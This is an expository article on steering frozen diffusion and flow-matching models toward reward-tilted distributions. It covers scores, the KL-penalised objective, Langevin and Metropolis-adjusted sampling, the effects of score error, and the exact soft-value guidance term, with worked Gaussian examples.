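# Sampling from reward-tilted distributions of generative models with scores, without retraining

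## The base model, the reward and the tilted target

Reward-tilted sampling steers a trained generative model towards outputs that rate well on some measure, without changing the model. A generative model is a program trained on many examples, such as photographs or the three-dimensional shapes of molecules, to produce new items of the same kind. Its users often want items with a particular quality, such as pictures that people will like or molecules that stick to a particular protein. A second program, the reward, rates any finished item for that quality. Tilting multiplies the probability of each output by a factor that grows with the reward, so good outputs become more common, while outputs that the model could never have produced remain impossible.

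The base model is the model that supplies the original probabilities. Here it is nearly always a diffusion model or a close relative, because these models provide the score, a quantity that makes steering possible.

### Density, score and KL divergence

An output x is a list of numbers. A 512 by 512 pixel colour image, for instance, is a point in a space of 786,432 dimensions. A generative model defines a probability distribution over that space, and its density p(x) is the probability per unit volume near x. Integrating p over a region gives the probability that an output falls there, and integrating it over the whole space gives 1.

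That last condition is a nuisance. It is easy enough to build a network that returns a positive number p̃(x) for every image, large for plausible images and small for static. Turning p̃ into a density means dividing by Z = ∫ p̃(x) dx, the normalising constant, which is an integral over every possible image and hopeless to compute. The score gets round this. It is the gradient of the log-density with respect to the sample:

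∇ log p(x) = ∇ log p̃(x) − ∇ log Z = ∇ log p̃(x).

Z is the same number for every x, so the gradient of log Z is zero and Z drops out of the score. The score is an arrow at each point of the space, pointing in the direction in which the density rises fastest. For the standard normal distribution N(0,1), the log-density is −x²/2 plus a constant and the score is −x, so the arrows point towards zero and grow longer further out. The score carries as much information as the density, as Lai, Song and colleagues point out in *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025). Adding up the arrows along a line between two points gives the difference in log-density between them, and the requirement that the density integrates to one fixes the remaining constant.

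The other tool is a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. The KL divergence from p to q is

KL(q‖p) = E_q[log(q(x)/p(x))],

where E_q means the average over outputs drawn from q. It is zero when q and p are the same and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, and it is infinite if q puts probability where p has none. Lu (2026), in *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models*, a set of summer-school lecture notes, recalls an inequality that helps in reading the number: no event can differ in probability between q and p by more than √(KL/2). A KL of 0.02 therefore caps every such difference at ten percentage points.

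### How a diffusion model generates

A diffusion model is built on a process that gradually adds Gaussian noise to a clean sample x_0. On the simplest schedule, the sample at noise level t is x_t = x_0 + √t z, where z is a standard normal vector independent of x_0. The density of x_t is the noised marginal p_t, a blurred version of the clean density. At a high enough final level T, the noise dominates the data, and p_T is close to a Gaussian that is easy to sample from. Other schedules also shrink the clean sample as they add noise. The general form is x_t = a_t x_0 + σ_t z, and the simplest schedule has a_t = 1 and σ_t = √t.

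The model then learns the score of p_t at every noise level. Learning only the score of the clean data would work badly, because images lie roughly on a thin surface in the space of all pixel values, and Lai and colleagues note that the score there may be undefined or unstable. Noise spreads probability over the whole space, including the gaps between clusters of data, so the score is meaningful wherever the sampler is.

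Training does not require knowing the density. Each step draws a clean example, a noise level and noise z, forms x_t, and fits the network to predict −z/σ_t from x_t and t alone, with squared error as the loss. Many combinations of clean example and noise give the same x_t, so the network cannot predict −z/σ_t exactly for each one. The prediction that minimizes the expected squared error is the average of −z/σ_t over those combinations, which is the score.

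The reason is short. The density p_t is a mixture of Gaussians, one centred on a_t x_0 for each clean sample x_0. Differentiating one of these Gaussians at x brings down a factor (a_t x_0 − x)/σ_t². Differentiating the log of the whole mixture averages that factor over the clean samples that could have led to x, in proportion to how probable each is given x:

∇ log p_t(x) = E[a_t x_0 − x | x_t = x] / σ_t².

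Since a_t x_0 − x_t is just −σ_t z, the right-hand side is the average the network has learned. Rearranging the same line gives Tweedie's formula:

E[x_0 | x_t = x] = (x + σ_t² ∇ log p_t(x)) / a_t.

One step of the right length along the score turns a noisy sample into a prediction of the clean one. Suppose the clean data follow N(0,1) and the noise has variance one. Then the noisy data follow p_t = N(0,2), the score is −x/2, and a noisy value of 2 yields a predicted clean value of 2 − 1 = 1. The prediction is an average. If the clean data formed two clusters at −5 and +5, a noisy value of 0 would yield the prediction 0, which is far from any real sample.

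Generation runs the noise levels downwards. The sampler draws pure noise at level T and then repeats one small operation: read off the score at the current level, move a little way along it, add a little fresh noise. On the simple schedule, a step of size h from level t to level t − h is

x ← x + h ∇ log p_t(x) + √h z.

Lu derives this by matching distributions. If x has density p_t before the step, it has density p_(t−h) afterwards, up to an error that vanishes as h shrinks. Only the distribution at each noise level has to agree, not the path of any individual sample, so there is also a deterministic version that takes half the step along the score, adds no fresh noise, and passes through the same noised marginals. The amount of computation depends mainly on the number of steps. The denoising diffusion probabilistic model of 2020, which set the pattern for the field, typically needed 1,000.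 *Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) runs FLUX.1, a text-to-image model with 12 billion parameters, in 28 steps.

Flow-matching models learn a velocity v, the average direction from clean sample to noise at a given noisy point, whereas diffusion models learn a score and derive the velocity from it (*A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models*, 2026). On the straight path x_t = (1 − t) x_0 + t z, the score and the velocity can each be computed from the other. *Intrinsic Distribution Matching* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the score as −(x + (1 − t) v)/t and the predicted clean sample as x − t v.

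A trained model does not reproduce its training data's distribution exactly, because its learned scores are slightly wrong and sampling takes a finite number of steps. Below, p means the distribution of the base model's actual outputs, since that is the distribution users have and want to tilt.

### Rewards

A reward is a function r(x) that assigns each finished output a number, with higher numbers being better. In image generation, the number usually represents human preference. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward on about five million votes from the Arena website, where visitors compared two images made from the same prompt and chose one. The images came from more than a hundred models. The team added one linear layer to Qwen3.6-27B, a large pretrained network, so that it outputs a single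 number for a prompt and an image. They then trained the network so that the preferred image in each pair tends to get the higher number.

That last step usually uses the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the probability that people prefer image A to image B at 1/(1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))). This probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so the zero point of r is arbitrary. Many image rewards are of this kind, and as *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) notes, developers train them on pairs and then use them to rate images one at a time. The tilted distribution does not depend on the zero point either, because adding a constant to r multiplies every probability by the same factor, which normalisation removes. The scale does matter, since doubling r has the same effect as doubling the strength of the tilt.

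For molecules, the reward is often an estimate of binding affinity, which is how tightly a candidate drug binds to its target protein. *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes learning this reward from laboratory measurements as the ideal, but the data sets are often small, so designers fall back on physics-based docking programs or the outputs of structure predictors such as AlphaFold3. Among docking programs, Glide is more accurate, but AutoDock Vina is much faster. Many of these programs provide no gradient, which rules out some sampling methods. A preference model for images, by contrast, is a neural network, so one can compute ∇r(x) to find which small change to an image would raise its reward.

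### The tilted distribution

Given a base density p, a reward r and a strength λ > 0, the tilted distribution is

p*(x) = p(x) exp(λ r(x)) / Z, with Z = E_p[exp(λ r(x))].

Uehara and colleagues describe the first factor as naturalness and the second as functionality. If one output's reward is two units higher than another's and λ = 1, tilting multiplies the odds in its favor by e², about 7.4, whatever those odds were before. An output that is a million times less likely than another under the base model stays unlikely unless its reward is much higher, and where p(x) is zero, p*(x) is also zero.

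The tilted distribution is defined only if Z is finite. Z is always finite when the reward is bounded above, but it can be infinite when the reward is unbounded. For example, with base N(0,1) and reward x², Z is infinite for every λ ≥ 1/2, because λx² then grows at least as fast as the log-density falls.

Sampling outputs with a given label y is a special case of sampling from a tilted distribution. Let r(x) be the log-probability that a classifier assigns to y given x. At λ = 1, the tilted distribution is proportional to p(x)p(y | x), which by Bayes' rule is proportional to p(x | y), the distribution of outputs with label y.

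Weighting the base model p by an exponential of the reward, rather than by some other increasing function, gives the distribution q over outputs that maximises the average reward minus a penalty for leaving the base model, E_q[r] − (1/λ) KL(q‖p). Without the penalty, the best q would put all its probability on the outputs with the highest reward and, as *Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors* (2026) notes, discard the information in the pretrained model. That information is worth keeping because the reward is usually an imperfect measure of quality. When Ban and colleagues trained an image model directly on a preference reward, the reward kept rising while the actual quality soon levelled off and then fell.

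The proof that p* is the maximiser takes one line. By definition log p* = log p + λ r − log Z, and putting this into KL(q‖p*) and rearranging gives

E_q[r] − (1/λ) KL(q‖p) = (1/λ) log Z − (1/λ) KL(q‖p*).

The first term on the right does not involve q. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when q = p*. Lu gives the same argument, and *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) presents it for λ = 1 as a fact about training. By the same identity, a sampler that produces some other distribution q falls short of the best achievable value by exactly KL(q‖p*)/λ.

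As λ goes to zero, the penalty dominates and p* approaches p. As λ goes to infinity, p* concentrates on the highest-reward outputs the base model can produce.

### A worked example

Let the base distribution be N(0,1) and the reward r(x) = x, so that larger numbers are better without limit. The tilted density is proportional to

exp(−x²/2 + λx) = exp(−(x − λ)²/2) · exp(λ²/2),

and since the last factor is a constant, p* is N(λ,1). Tilting has slid the bell curve to the right by λ and left its width alone. The mean reward is λ. For the KL divergence, the log of p*(x)/p(x) is λx − λ²/2, and its average under p* is λ² − λ²/2 = λ²/2.

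| Strength λ | Mean reward | KL(p*‖p) | Share of base samples above that mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 16% |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.3% |
| 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 0.13% |

Mean reward grows in proportion to λ and the KL divergence in proportion to λ², so each further unit of reward adds more divergence than the one before. The first unit adds 0.5 to the KL and the third adds 2.5. At strength λ, a small further gain in mean reward increases the KL by λ times that gain. The penalty coefficient is 1/λ, so the added penalty equals the gain and the penalised objective is at its maximum there.

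Of all distributions with the same mean reward, p* has the smallest divergence from the base. A normal distribution with mean λ and standard deviation 0.5, half that of p*, also has mean reward λ, but its divergence from the base is λ²/2 + 0.32. The extra 0.32 comes from the narrower spread and adds no reward. A sampler that always returned the single value λ would have the same mean reward too, but infinite divergence. A high average reward is therefore weak evidence that a method samples from p*, so one also has to check the spread of its outputs.

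### Sampling with frozen weights

In the example, we can write down p* and sample from it directly, but this is impossible with an image model. There, we can evaluate the base model's score at each noise level, draw samples from the base model, and evaluate the reward and sometimes its gradient. Computing p(x) or Z is impractical, and we have no samples from p* to learn from.

One way to sample from p* is to retrain the base model until its outputs follow p*, which is the aim of reinforcement learning from human feedback. The other is to keep the weights frozen and change only the sampling procedure. Uehara and colleagues note that this approach is simple to implement, often needs no training once a reward is available, and can improve a model that has already been fine-tuned. A new reward or λ takes effect immediately, but every sample requires extra computation.

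The task is to sample from p*(x) ∝ p(x) exp(λ r(x)) without changing the base model's weights. The reward applies to finished outputs, but a diffusion sampler determines most of the output while the sample is still largely noise. An exact method therefore needs a measure of the reward each noisy state is expected to lead to, which the soft value defines precisely. At noise level zero this problem disappears, and the score of the tilted distribution follows directly from the definition of p*.

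## The score of the tilted distribution and Langevin sampling from it

Taking the logarithm of p*(x) = p(x) exp(λ r(x)) / Z gives

log p*(x) = log p(x) + λ r(x) − log Z.

Z does not depend on x, so it drops out of the gradient, as it did for the base score:

∇ log p*(x) = ∇ log p(x) + λ ∇r(x).

The score of the tilted distribution is the base score plus λ times the gradient of the reward. The base model supplies the first term at noise level zero, and automatic differentiation supplies the second if the reward is a neural network. The formula cannot be used with docking programs that provide no gradient.

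For example, suppose the base is N(0,1), the reward is r(x) = −(x − 3)²/2, which peaks at 3, and λ = 1. The base score is −x and the reward gradient is 3 − x. Their sum, 3 − 2x, equals −(x − 1.5)/0.5, which is the score of N(1.5, 0.5). The tilted distribution therefore has a mean halfway between the base mean and the peak of the reward, and half the base variance.

The same sum appears in Bayesian inference, where p is the prior, exp(r) is the likelihood of an observation, and p* is the posterior. Suppose we want to recover an image x from a blurred and noisy measurement y = Ax + noise, where the matrix A describes the blur and the noise has variance v. The reward is then −‖y − Ax‖²/(2v) and its gradient is Aᵀ(y − Ax)/v. Xun, Gupta and Price (2025), in *Posterior Sampling by Combining Diffusion Models with Annealed Langevin Dynamics*, add this gradient to a learned score.

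### The Langevin equation

Following the score uphill would take every sample to a nearby peak of p*, which is optimisation, not sampling. Langevin dynamics adds the right amount of noise to keep the samples spread out:

dX = ∇ log p*(X) dτ + √2 dB.

B is Brownian motion, whose change over a short time dτ is Gaussian with variance dτ. The time τ measures how long the walk has run and is separate from the noise level t of a diffusion model, which stays at zero throughout.

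To see why p* is the stationary distribution, let q be the density of X at time τ. It obeys the Fokker–Planck equation,

∂q/∂τ = −∇·(q ∇ log p*) + Δq = ∇·(q ∇ log(q/p*)).

The first term in the middle expression is the drift, which moves probability towards regions where p* is high. The second is the noise, which moves probability from regions where q is high to regions where it is lower. If q = p*, then log(q/p*) is zero everywhere and the two flows cancel at every point. For example, if the target is N(0,1), the drift at x = 2 moves probability inwards at a rate of 2p*(2), and the noise moves it outwards at the same rate.

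The equation also shows that q approaches p*. Differentiating the KL divergence along the walk gives

d/dτ KL(q‖p*) = −E_q ‖∇ log(q/p*)‖²,

so the divergence keeps falling until q and p* agree. A sampler's shortfall from the best penalised reward is KL(q‖p*)/λ, as the previous section showed, so the exact walk improves that objective at every moment.

Paul Langevin introduced his equation in 1908 to describe a particle jostled by the molecules of a fluid. Strasman (2026), in *A Stochastic Analysis Perspective on Diffusion Models*, credits the stepwise version that computers use to Parisi in 1981. Chemists had already published a variant with an accept-or-reject step in 1978, and Julian Besag proposed it to statisticians in 1994. These methods assumed that the user could write down the target density up to a constant. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of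 the Data Distribution*, replaced the exact score with a network trained on images and generated new images by Langevin steps. Adding the reward's gradient to the learned score then became a way to steer a generative model.

### When the walk converges quickly

The best-understood targets are strongly log-concave. A density is α-strongly log-concave if its logarithm curves downwards by at least α in every direction at every point. A normal distribution with variance s² has α = 1/s². Strasman gives a short proof that Langevin dynamics converges exponentially fast on such targets. The proof compares two walks with the same noise, one started from an arbitrary point and the other from a sample of p*. The noise cancels in their difference, and the scores pull them together, so the distance between them shrinks at least as fast as exp(−ατ). The second walk has distribution p* at all times, so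 the first approaches p* at that rate.

Curvatures add as scores do, so it is easy to check whether a tilt preserves log-concavity. Suppose the base is m-strongly log-concave.

- If the reward is concave, p* is at least as strongly log-concave as the base. Linear rewards are in this class, and so is the blurred-image reward above. In the N(1.5, 0.5) example, the base and the reward each contribute 1, giving α = 2.
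- If the reward curves upwards by at most κ, p* is strongly log-concave as long as λκ < m. For base N(0,1) and reward x², this means λ < 1/2, which is also the point at which Z becomes infinite.
- If the reward curves upwards more sharply, the tilt can split a single peak into several. With base N(0,1), reward |x| and λ = 4, the tilted density is proportional to exp(−(|x| − 4)²/2), which has separate peaks at −4 and 4.

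A weaker condition, the log-Sobolev inequality, also gives fast convergence. It requires

KL(q‖p*) ≤ (1/2α) E_q ‖∇ log(q/p*)‖² for every q.

Substituting this into the formula for the rate of change of the divergence shows that KL(q‖p*) falls at least as fast as exp(−2ατ). The condition can hold even with some departure from log-concavity. Lee, Lu and Tan (2022), in *Convergence for score-based generative modeling with polynomial complexity*, note that it still holds under bounded perturbations, which include tilting by any bounded reward. But α may become much smaller. By a standard bound, it shrinks by at most a factor of exp(λ(max r − min r)), which is about 22,000 if the reward ranges over 10 units and λ = 1.

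Distributions of natural images are far from log-concave, so these guarantees do not apply to them directly. Xun and colleagues point out that a rough reconstruction of an image may confine the remaining uncertainty to a region where the distribution is close to log-concave. The guarantees are more useful in that case.

### Steps of finite size

A computer has to move in steps. With step size η and a fresh standard normal vector z each time, the update is

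x ← x + η (∇ log p(x) + λ ∇r(x)) + √(2η) z.

The Langevin step resembles the diffusion step from the previous section, x ← x + h ∇ log p_t(x) + √h z, but adds twice as much noise variance for the same movement along the score. It is meant to leave the distribution unchanged, whereas the diffusion step moves samples from one noised marginal to the next, less noisy one.

It does so only approximately, because the score changes during the step while the update keeps using its value at the start. For the target N(1.5, 0.5) and η = 0.1, the update becomes

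x ← 0.8x + 0.3 + √0.2 z.

The mean settles where m = 0.8m + 0.3, which is the correct value of 1.5. The variance settles where V = 0.64V + 0.2, which is 0.556, not 0.5. For any normal target with variance s², the stationary variance is

s² / (1 − η/(2s²)).

*From Continuous Dynamics to Practical Gradient-Based Samplers* (Chok, 2026) derives this for s² = 1. The error always makes the samples too spread out. Once η reaches 2s², which is 1 here, the updates overshoot so far that the chain has no stationary distribution.

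Smaller steps reduce the bias, but the chain needs more of them. If the chain starts from base samples, its mean is 1.48 after 20 steps of size 0.1. With η = 0.01, it takes about 220 steps to get equally close to the target mean, and the variance settles at 0.505.

Small errors, such as an excess variance of 11%, add up over many dimensions. *Rapid Convergence of the Unadjusted Langevin Algorithm* (2019) gives the exact KL bias for normal targets. In this example, the bias is 0.0029 per coordinate with η = 0.1. A 512 by 512 colour image has 786,432 coordinates. If they were independent and each had this bias, the total would be about 2,260. Reducing the total to 0.02 would require η of about 0.00032, and the chain would then need about 7,200 steps to remove 99% of the initial error in its mean. Each step calls the base model and the reward once.

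In this example, a stronger tilt requires a smaller step size. At strength λ, the target has variance 1/(1 + λ), so the chain is stable only for η < 2/(1 + λ). At λ = 99, the step size must be below 0.02. In many dimensions, as Chok explains, the narrowest direction limits the step size, while the widest determines how many steps the chain needs. Rescaling the space so that all directions have similar widths helps, if one can estimate those widths.

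The Leimkuhler–Matthews scheme improves the update with little extra computation by replacing z with the average of the current and previous noise vectors. For a normal target, this makes the error in the variance exactly zero. When Chok compared the two updates on a 25-dimensional normal target, the averaged version had far less bias at the same step size.

### The Metropolis correction

An accept-or-reject test removes the step-size bias for any target. The Langevin update then only proposes a new point x′. The chain moves there with probability

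min{1, [p*(x′) g(x | x′)] / [p*(x) g(x′ | x)]},

and otherwise stays at x for another step. Here g(x′ | x) is the density of proposing x′ from x, which is normal with mean x + η∇ log p*(x) and variance 2η. The test makes movement from x to x′ as frequent as movement from x′ to x once the chain has distribution p*, so p* is exactly stationary for any η. Z cancels in the ratio.

What does not cancel is the base density. The ratio of target densities is

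p*(x′)/p*(x) = [p(x′)/p(x)] · exp(λ r(x′) − λ r(x)).

Two calls to the reward give the second factor. The first needs p up to a constant, and a diffusion model provides only its gradient. One can recover the ratio by adding up the score along the straight line between the two points:

log p(x′) − log p(x) = ∫₀¹ ∇ log p(x + u(x′ − x)) · (x′ − x) du.

In the running example with η = 0.1, suppose the chain is at 1.5 and proposes 2.5. Integrating the base score −x from 1.5 to 2.5 gives −2. The reward rises by 1, so the log of the target ratio is −1. The proposal densities add 0.9, because the drift makes the reverse move, from 2.5 to 1.5, more likely to be proposed. The chain accepts with probability exp(−0.1), about 90%.

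*Probabilistic Mass Mapping with Neural Score Estimation* (2022), a cosmology paper on mapping dark matter, approximates the integral with Simpson's rule, which combines the score at a few points along the line. Lam, Farghly and colleagues show in *Metropolis-Adjusted Diffusion Models* (2026) that one extra score evaluation at the midpoint is accurate enough for small steps. They also give an exact method that replaces the integral with random points on the line and a sequence of coin tosses designed to accept with the right probability. This method uses a slightly different acceptance rule and needs an unpredictable number of score evaluations. *Score-Based Metropolis-Hastings Algorithms* (2025) instead trains an acceptance function from the estimated score.

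Lam and colleagues measured the effect on image models without a reward, inserting one Langevin step after each deterministic diffusion step. They used the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images; lower is better. On 64 by 64 pixel ImageNet images, unadjusted Langevin steps worsened the distance from 2.32 to 3.64, while steps with the midpoint correction improved it to 2.15. Using the same computation for more diffusion steps left it at 2.32. On photographs of human and animal faces, the corrected steps improved it by at most a few hundredths.

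Bias from the step size can therefore outweigh the benefit of the Langevin steps. The correction for this bias is exact only if the score is exact. A network's output need not be the gradient of any function, and when it isn't, the integral of the score depends on the path between the two points, so the density ratio is not well defined. Chok advises leaving out the correction when the computation it requires outweighs the harm from the bias, and comparing results across several small step sizes instead.

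### Separated modes

A mode is a region of high density surrounded by lower density. Langevin dynamics takes small steps, so to get from one mode to another it has to cross the low-density region between them, moving against the score.

With the base ½N(−4,1) + ½N(4,1), the reward r(x) = x/8 and λ = 1, tilting moves both bell curves to the right by 1/8 and makes the right one's weight e times the left one's. The right mode should therefore hold e/(1 + e), or 73%, of the probability. Chains that start from base samples begin with half in each mode. They complete the shift of 1/8 almost at once, but very few move between modes.

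The waiting time has an exact integral formula in one dimension. In this example, a walk takes on average about 2,000 units of τ, or 200,000 steps at η = 0.01, to get from the left mode to the right. After 10,000 steps, the right mode holds about 52% of the chains, and the mean reward has risen by only about 0.03, when it should rise by 0.247. Doubling the distance between the modes multiplies the waiting time by billions.

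The failure is hard to detect from the score within either mode. Song and Ermon show why with a mixture πp₁ + (1 − π)p₂ of two distributions that do not overlap. Wherever p₁ is positive, the score of the mixture is ∇ log p₁, because π only adds a constant to the log density. The score therefore does not depend on the weights of the modes, and a sampler that uses only the score near its current point cannot recover them. In their experiment, one mode had one fifth of the probability and the other had four fifths, and Langevin dynamics sampled them in the wrong proportions even with the exact score.

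Lai and colleagues add that the problem becomes much worse in high dimension. *On the Hardness of Sampling from Mixture Distributions via Langevin Dynamics* (2024) describes an earlier construction, close to a mixture of two well-separated normal distributions, on which the chain fails to find one of the modes within an exponential number of steps. Starting from base samples avoids this failure, since the base model has already put samples in every mode it covers. But it does not correct the relative weights of the modes, which a tilt is often mainly meant to change. If the reward is higher for pictures of dogs than for pictures of cats, for example, a local walk would have to turn cats into dogs through a series of plausible images. For some rewards, no efficient algorithm can sample from p*.

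### Errors in the learned score

Even within a single mode, Langevin dynamics depends on a score that a network learned from data. Song and Ermon point out that training therefore does little to control the network's output where data are scarce. When they fitted a score to a two-dimensional mixture of normal distributions, it was reliable only very near the modes. On small colour photographs, the training loss fluctuated irregularly until they added noise of variance 0.0001, too faint to see. In practice, the "clean" score is usually a network's output at a very low noise level, so Langevin dynamics samples from the product of exp(λr) and a slightly blurred base distribution.

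Tilting makes this worse, since the reward gradient may push a sample off the data and rely on the base score to pull it back. One can put a number on the effect. If e(x) is the size of the score error at x, its mean square under the tilted distribution is

E_p*[e²] = E_p[e² exp(λr)] / Z.

Errors in regions where the base model has low probability but the reward is high are weighted much more heavily under p* than they were in training.

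Training minimises the average squared error of the score, so the natural assumption about its accuracy is a bound on that average, the L² condition E_p[e²] ≤ ε². This is enough for diffusion sampling from the base, provided the bound holds on average across all the noise levels. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Langevin Dynamics to Score Function Error*, summarise a series of results in which the largest error in the probability of any event grows in proportion to ε, the number of steps is polynomial in the dimension, and the data need not be log-concave.

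For Langevin dynamics, Yang and Wibisono (2022), in *Convergence of the Inexact Langevin Algorithm in KL Divergence*, assume a bound on an exponential moment:

ε_exp² = (1/c) log E[exp(c e²)] < ∞.

The average is over the target distribution, and c is a constant. If the target satisfies the log-Sobolev inequality and c = 1/α, then

KL(q‖p*) ≤ exp(−ατ/2) KL(q₀‖p*) + (2/α) ε_exp²,

where q₀ is the starting distribution. Finite steps add a term proportional to the dimension times η. Running the chain for longer removes the first term and never makes the second grow.

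The exponential condition is much more sensitive to rare, large errors than the average squared error is. Suppose the score is perfect except in a region of probability e⁻⁵⁰, where it is off by 20. The average squared error is 400e⁻⁵⁰, which is less than 10⁻¹⁹. With c = 1, the exponential moment is about e⁴⁰⁰ · e⁻⁵⁰ = e³⁵⁰, so ε_exp² is about 350 and the guarantee is useless. The exponential condition still allows unbounded errors if large ones are rare enough. Yang and Wibisono give the example of a normal target and an estimated score based on a slightly wrong variance. The error grows with distance from the centre, but the exponential moment is finite for small c.

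They left open whether an L² bound might be enough. Lee and colleagues had found that under such a bound, the long-run distribution of the walk can be arbitrarily far from the target. They could guarantee accuracy only for a moderate running time from a starting distribution already close to the target. Cao and colleagues then showed that an L² bound can be insufficient even for a normal distribution. Their target has identity covariance in d dimensions and is centred at distance 7√d from the origin. Their estimated score is exact at distances above 5√d from the origin, where nearly all the probability lies, but points back towards the origin at distances below 4√d. The average error is exponentially small in d, yet a walk started from a standard normal distribution stays trapped near the origin for a time exponential in d.

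They simulated this in 50 dimensions, running the walk for 1,000 steps. The average score error was zero to every digit they recorded, but the KL divergence of the samples was about 30,800, compared with 8.4 with the exact score. The inexact score was constructed to be adversarial, and it is an open question whether ordinary training produces anything this bad.

Starting the walk near the data helps, except when the score has memorised its training examples and the walk starts at one of them. In a second construction, Cao and colleagues use such a score, and each training example traps any walk that begins there. They tested a milder version by overfitting a network to 1,000 points from a 50-dimensional normal distribution. Chains started at the training points ended clearly further from the target than chains started at fresh samples. For tilting, this favours starting from newly generated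 outputs of the base model over its training data.

However, a good starting distribution does not guarantee that the score estimate stays accurate throughout the run. Xun and colleagues consider Langevin sampling that starts from the base N(0,1) and moves to the posterior after a precise measurement of x. Averaged over possible measurements, the samples have variance 1 at the start and end, but less in between. In high dimension, a distribution with even slightly smaller variance concentrates in a region with exponentially small probability under the base distribution, so a bound on the average error barely limits the error there. With a fixed reward, even the final samples need not match the base distribution, because there is no average over measurements to turn p* back into p.

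Diffusion sampling avoids this problem because its samples stay close, at every noise level, to the distribution on which the network learned the score for that level. To avoid it when sampling from p*, a sampler needs the tilted distribution's score at every noise level. The simple sum gives this score only when there is no noise. As Xun and colleagues note for measurements, the extra term is easy to compute for clean data but hard for noisy data, where it depends on all the clean samples that a noisy one might become.

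## The exact guidance term at each noise level

Adding noise of level t to samples from p* gives a distribution p*_t. Its score is the base score ∇ log p_t plus one term, which has an exact formula.

### The soft value

The density p*_t(x) is an integral over the clean samples that noise could have turned into x:

p*_t(x) = (1/Z) ∫ N(x; a_t x_0, σ_t²) p(x_0) exp(λ r(x_0)) dx_0,

where N(x; m, v) is the normal density with mean m and variance v in each coordinate. The first two factors in the integral are the joint density of x_0 and x under the base model, which also equals p_t(x) p(x_0 | x_t = x). Moving p_t(x) outside the integral leaves an average:

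p*_t(x) = p_t(x) E[exp(λ r(x_0)) | x_t = x] / Z.

The logarithm of this average is the soft value,

V_t(x) = log E[exp(λ r(x_0)) | x_t = x],

so p*_t(x) ∝ p_t(x) exp(V_t(x)), and taking gradients gives

∇ log p*_t(x) = ∇ log p_t(x) + ∇V_t(x).

The exact guidance term is therefore ∇V_t.

The average appears because a noisy sample could have come from many clean outputs, so tilting scales the density at a noisy point in proportion to the average of exp(λ r) over those outputs. Rare, high rewards can dominate this average. Suppose λ = 1 and a noisy image has a 1% chance of becoming an output with reward 10, and otherwise becomes one with reward 0. Its expected reward is only 0.1, but its soft value is log(0.99 + 0.01e¹⁰), or about 5.4. A noisy image that always leads to a reward of 1 has a soft value of 1. The tilt therefore increases the first image's density about 81 times as much as the second's,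 even though the first image's expected reward is a tenth as large.

Lu notes that for small λ, V_t is close to λ times the expected reward. The next term in the expansion is λ²/2 times the variance of the reward given x_t, so the approximation is poor when the reward is very uncertain given the noisy sample.

At noise level zero, V_0 = λ r, and the formula reduces to the one for the clean tilted score. At very high noise, x_t carries almost no information about x_0, so V_t is close to log Z everywhere and the guidance term vanishes. In between, Tweedie's formula gives it a simple meaning. Applying the formula to p*_t and p_t and subtracting yields

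∇V_t(x) = (a_t/σ_t²) (E*[x_0 | x_t = x] − E[x_0 | x_t = x]),

where E* weights each possible clean output by exp(λ r). The guidance term points from the base model's predicted clean sample towards the reward-weighted prediction.

*Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* calls V_t intractable, and most practical methods use a plug-in estimate from one or a few predicted clean samples. Lu also derives a differential equation for exp(V_t), but solving it is no easier than computing the average.

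### The Gaussian example under noise

With base N(0,1), reward r(x) = −(x − 3)²/2 and λ = 1, we can calculate everything. Take the noise level at which signal and noise each have variance 0.5, so that x_t = (x_0 + z)/√2. Given x_t = x, the clean sample is normal with mean x/√2 and variance 0.5. For any normal x_0 with mean m and variance s²,

E[exp(−(x_0 − 3)²/2)] = exp(−(m − 3)²/(2(1 + s²))) / √(1 + s²).

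Setting m = x/√2 and s² = 0.5 gives

V_t(x) = −(x/√2 − 3)²/3 + constant,

∇V_t(x) = (√2/3)(3 − x/√2).

At x = 0, the guidance term is √2, or about 1.41. We can check this against the tilted distribution, which is N(1.5, 0.5). Adding the noise turns it into N(1.06, 0.75), whose score at 0 is 1.06/0.75 = 1.41. The base score at 0 is zero, so the guidance term equals the full score of the noised tilted distribution.

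The reward gradient at the noisy point is 3 − x, which is 3 at x = 0. This is 2.12 times the exact guidance term, for two reasons. First, moving the noisy point by one unit moves the predicted clean sample by only 1/√2, which accounts for a factor of √2. Second, the clean sample is still uncertain, and the exponential average already gives more weight to the possible values closest to 3, so moving the centre of the distribution raises the average less. This accounts for the remaining factor of 1 + s² = 1.5.

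The gap between the exact term and the reward gradient widens as noise increases. At x = 0, the reward gradient is always 3, while the exact term is 2.08 when noise makes up 25% of the variance, 0.86 at 75% and 0.15 at 99%. If a sampler starts from nearly pure noise and adds the reward gradient instead of the exact term at every noise level, its outputs follow N(2, 0.33) instead of the correct N(1.5, 0.5), so their mean is too close to the peak of the reward and their variance is too small.

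### Doob's h-transform

The same term appears if we follow the sampler one step at a time. Let the base sampler move from x_t to x_s, at a lower noise level s, with density p(x_s | x_t). Doob's h-transform, named after the probabilist Joseph Doob, changes this density to

p*(x_s | x_t) = p(x_s | x_t) exp(V_s(x_s)) / exp(V_t(x_t)).

The h in the name is the function exp(V_t). Its value at x_t is the average of exp(V_s(x_s)) over the base sampler's moves from x_t to x_s, so the new density integrates to one. Suppose the base sampler moves with equal probability to a state where exp(V_s) is 3 or to one where it is 1. The average is 2, so the transform changes the probabilities to 3/4 and 1/4.

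A small diffusion step is Gaussian. On the simple schedule, a step of size δ has mean x + δ∇ log p_t(x) and variance δ. Over such a short distance the soft value is almost linear, and tilting a normal distribution by a linear function only slides its mean. Here the mean moves by δ∇V_t(x), and the sampler's update becomes

x ← x + δ (∇ log p_t(x) + ∇V_t(x)) + √δ z.

In the limit of small steps, with u = T − t measuring progress from noise to data, this is the guided reverse equation

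dx = (∇ log p_t(x) + ∇V_t(x)) du + dB.

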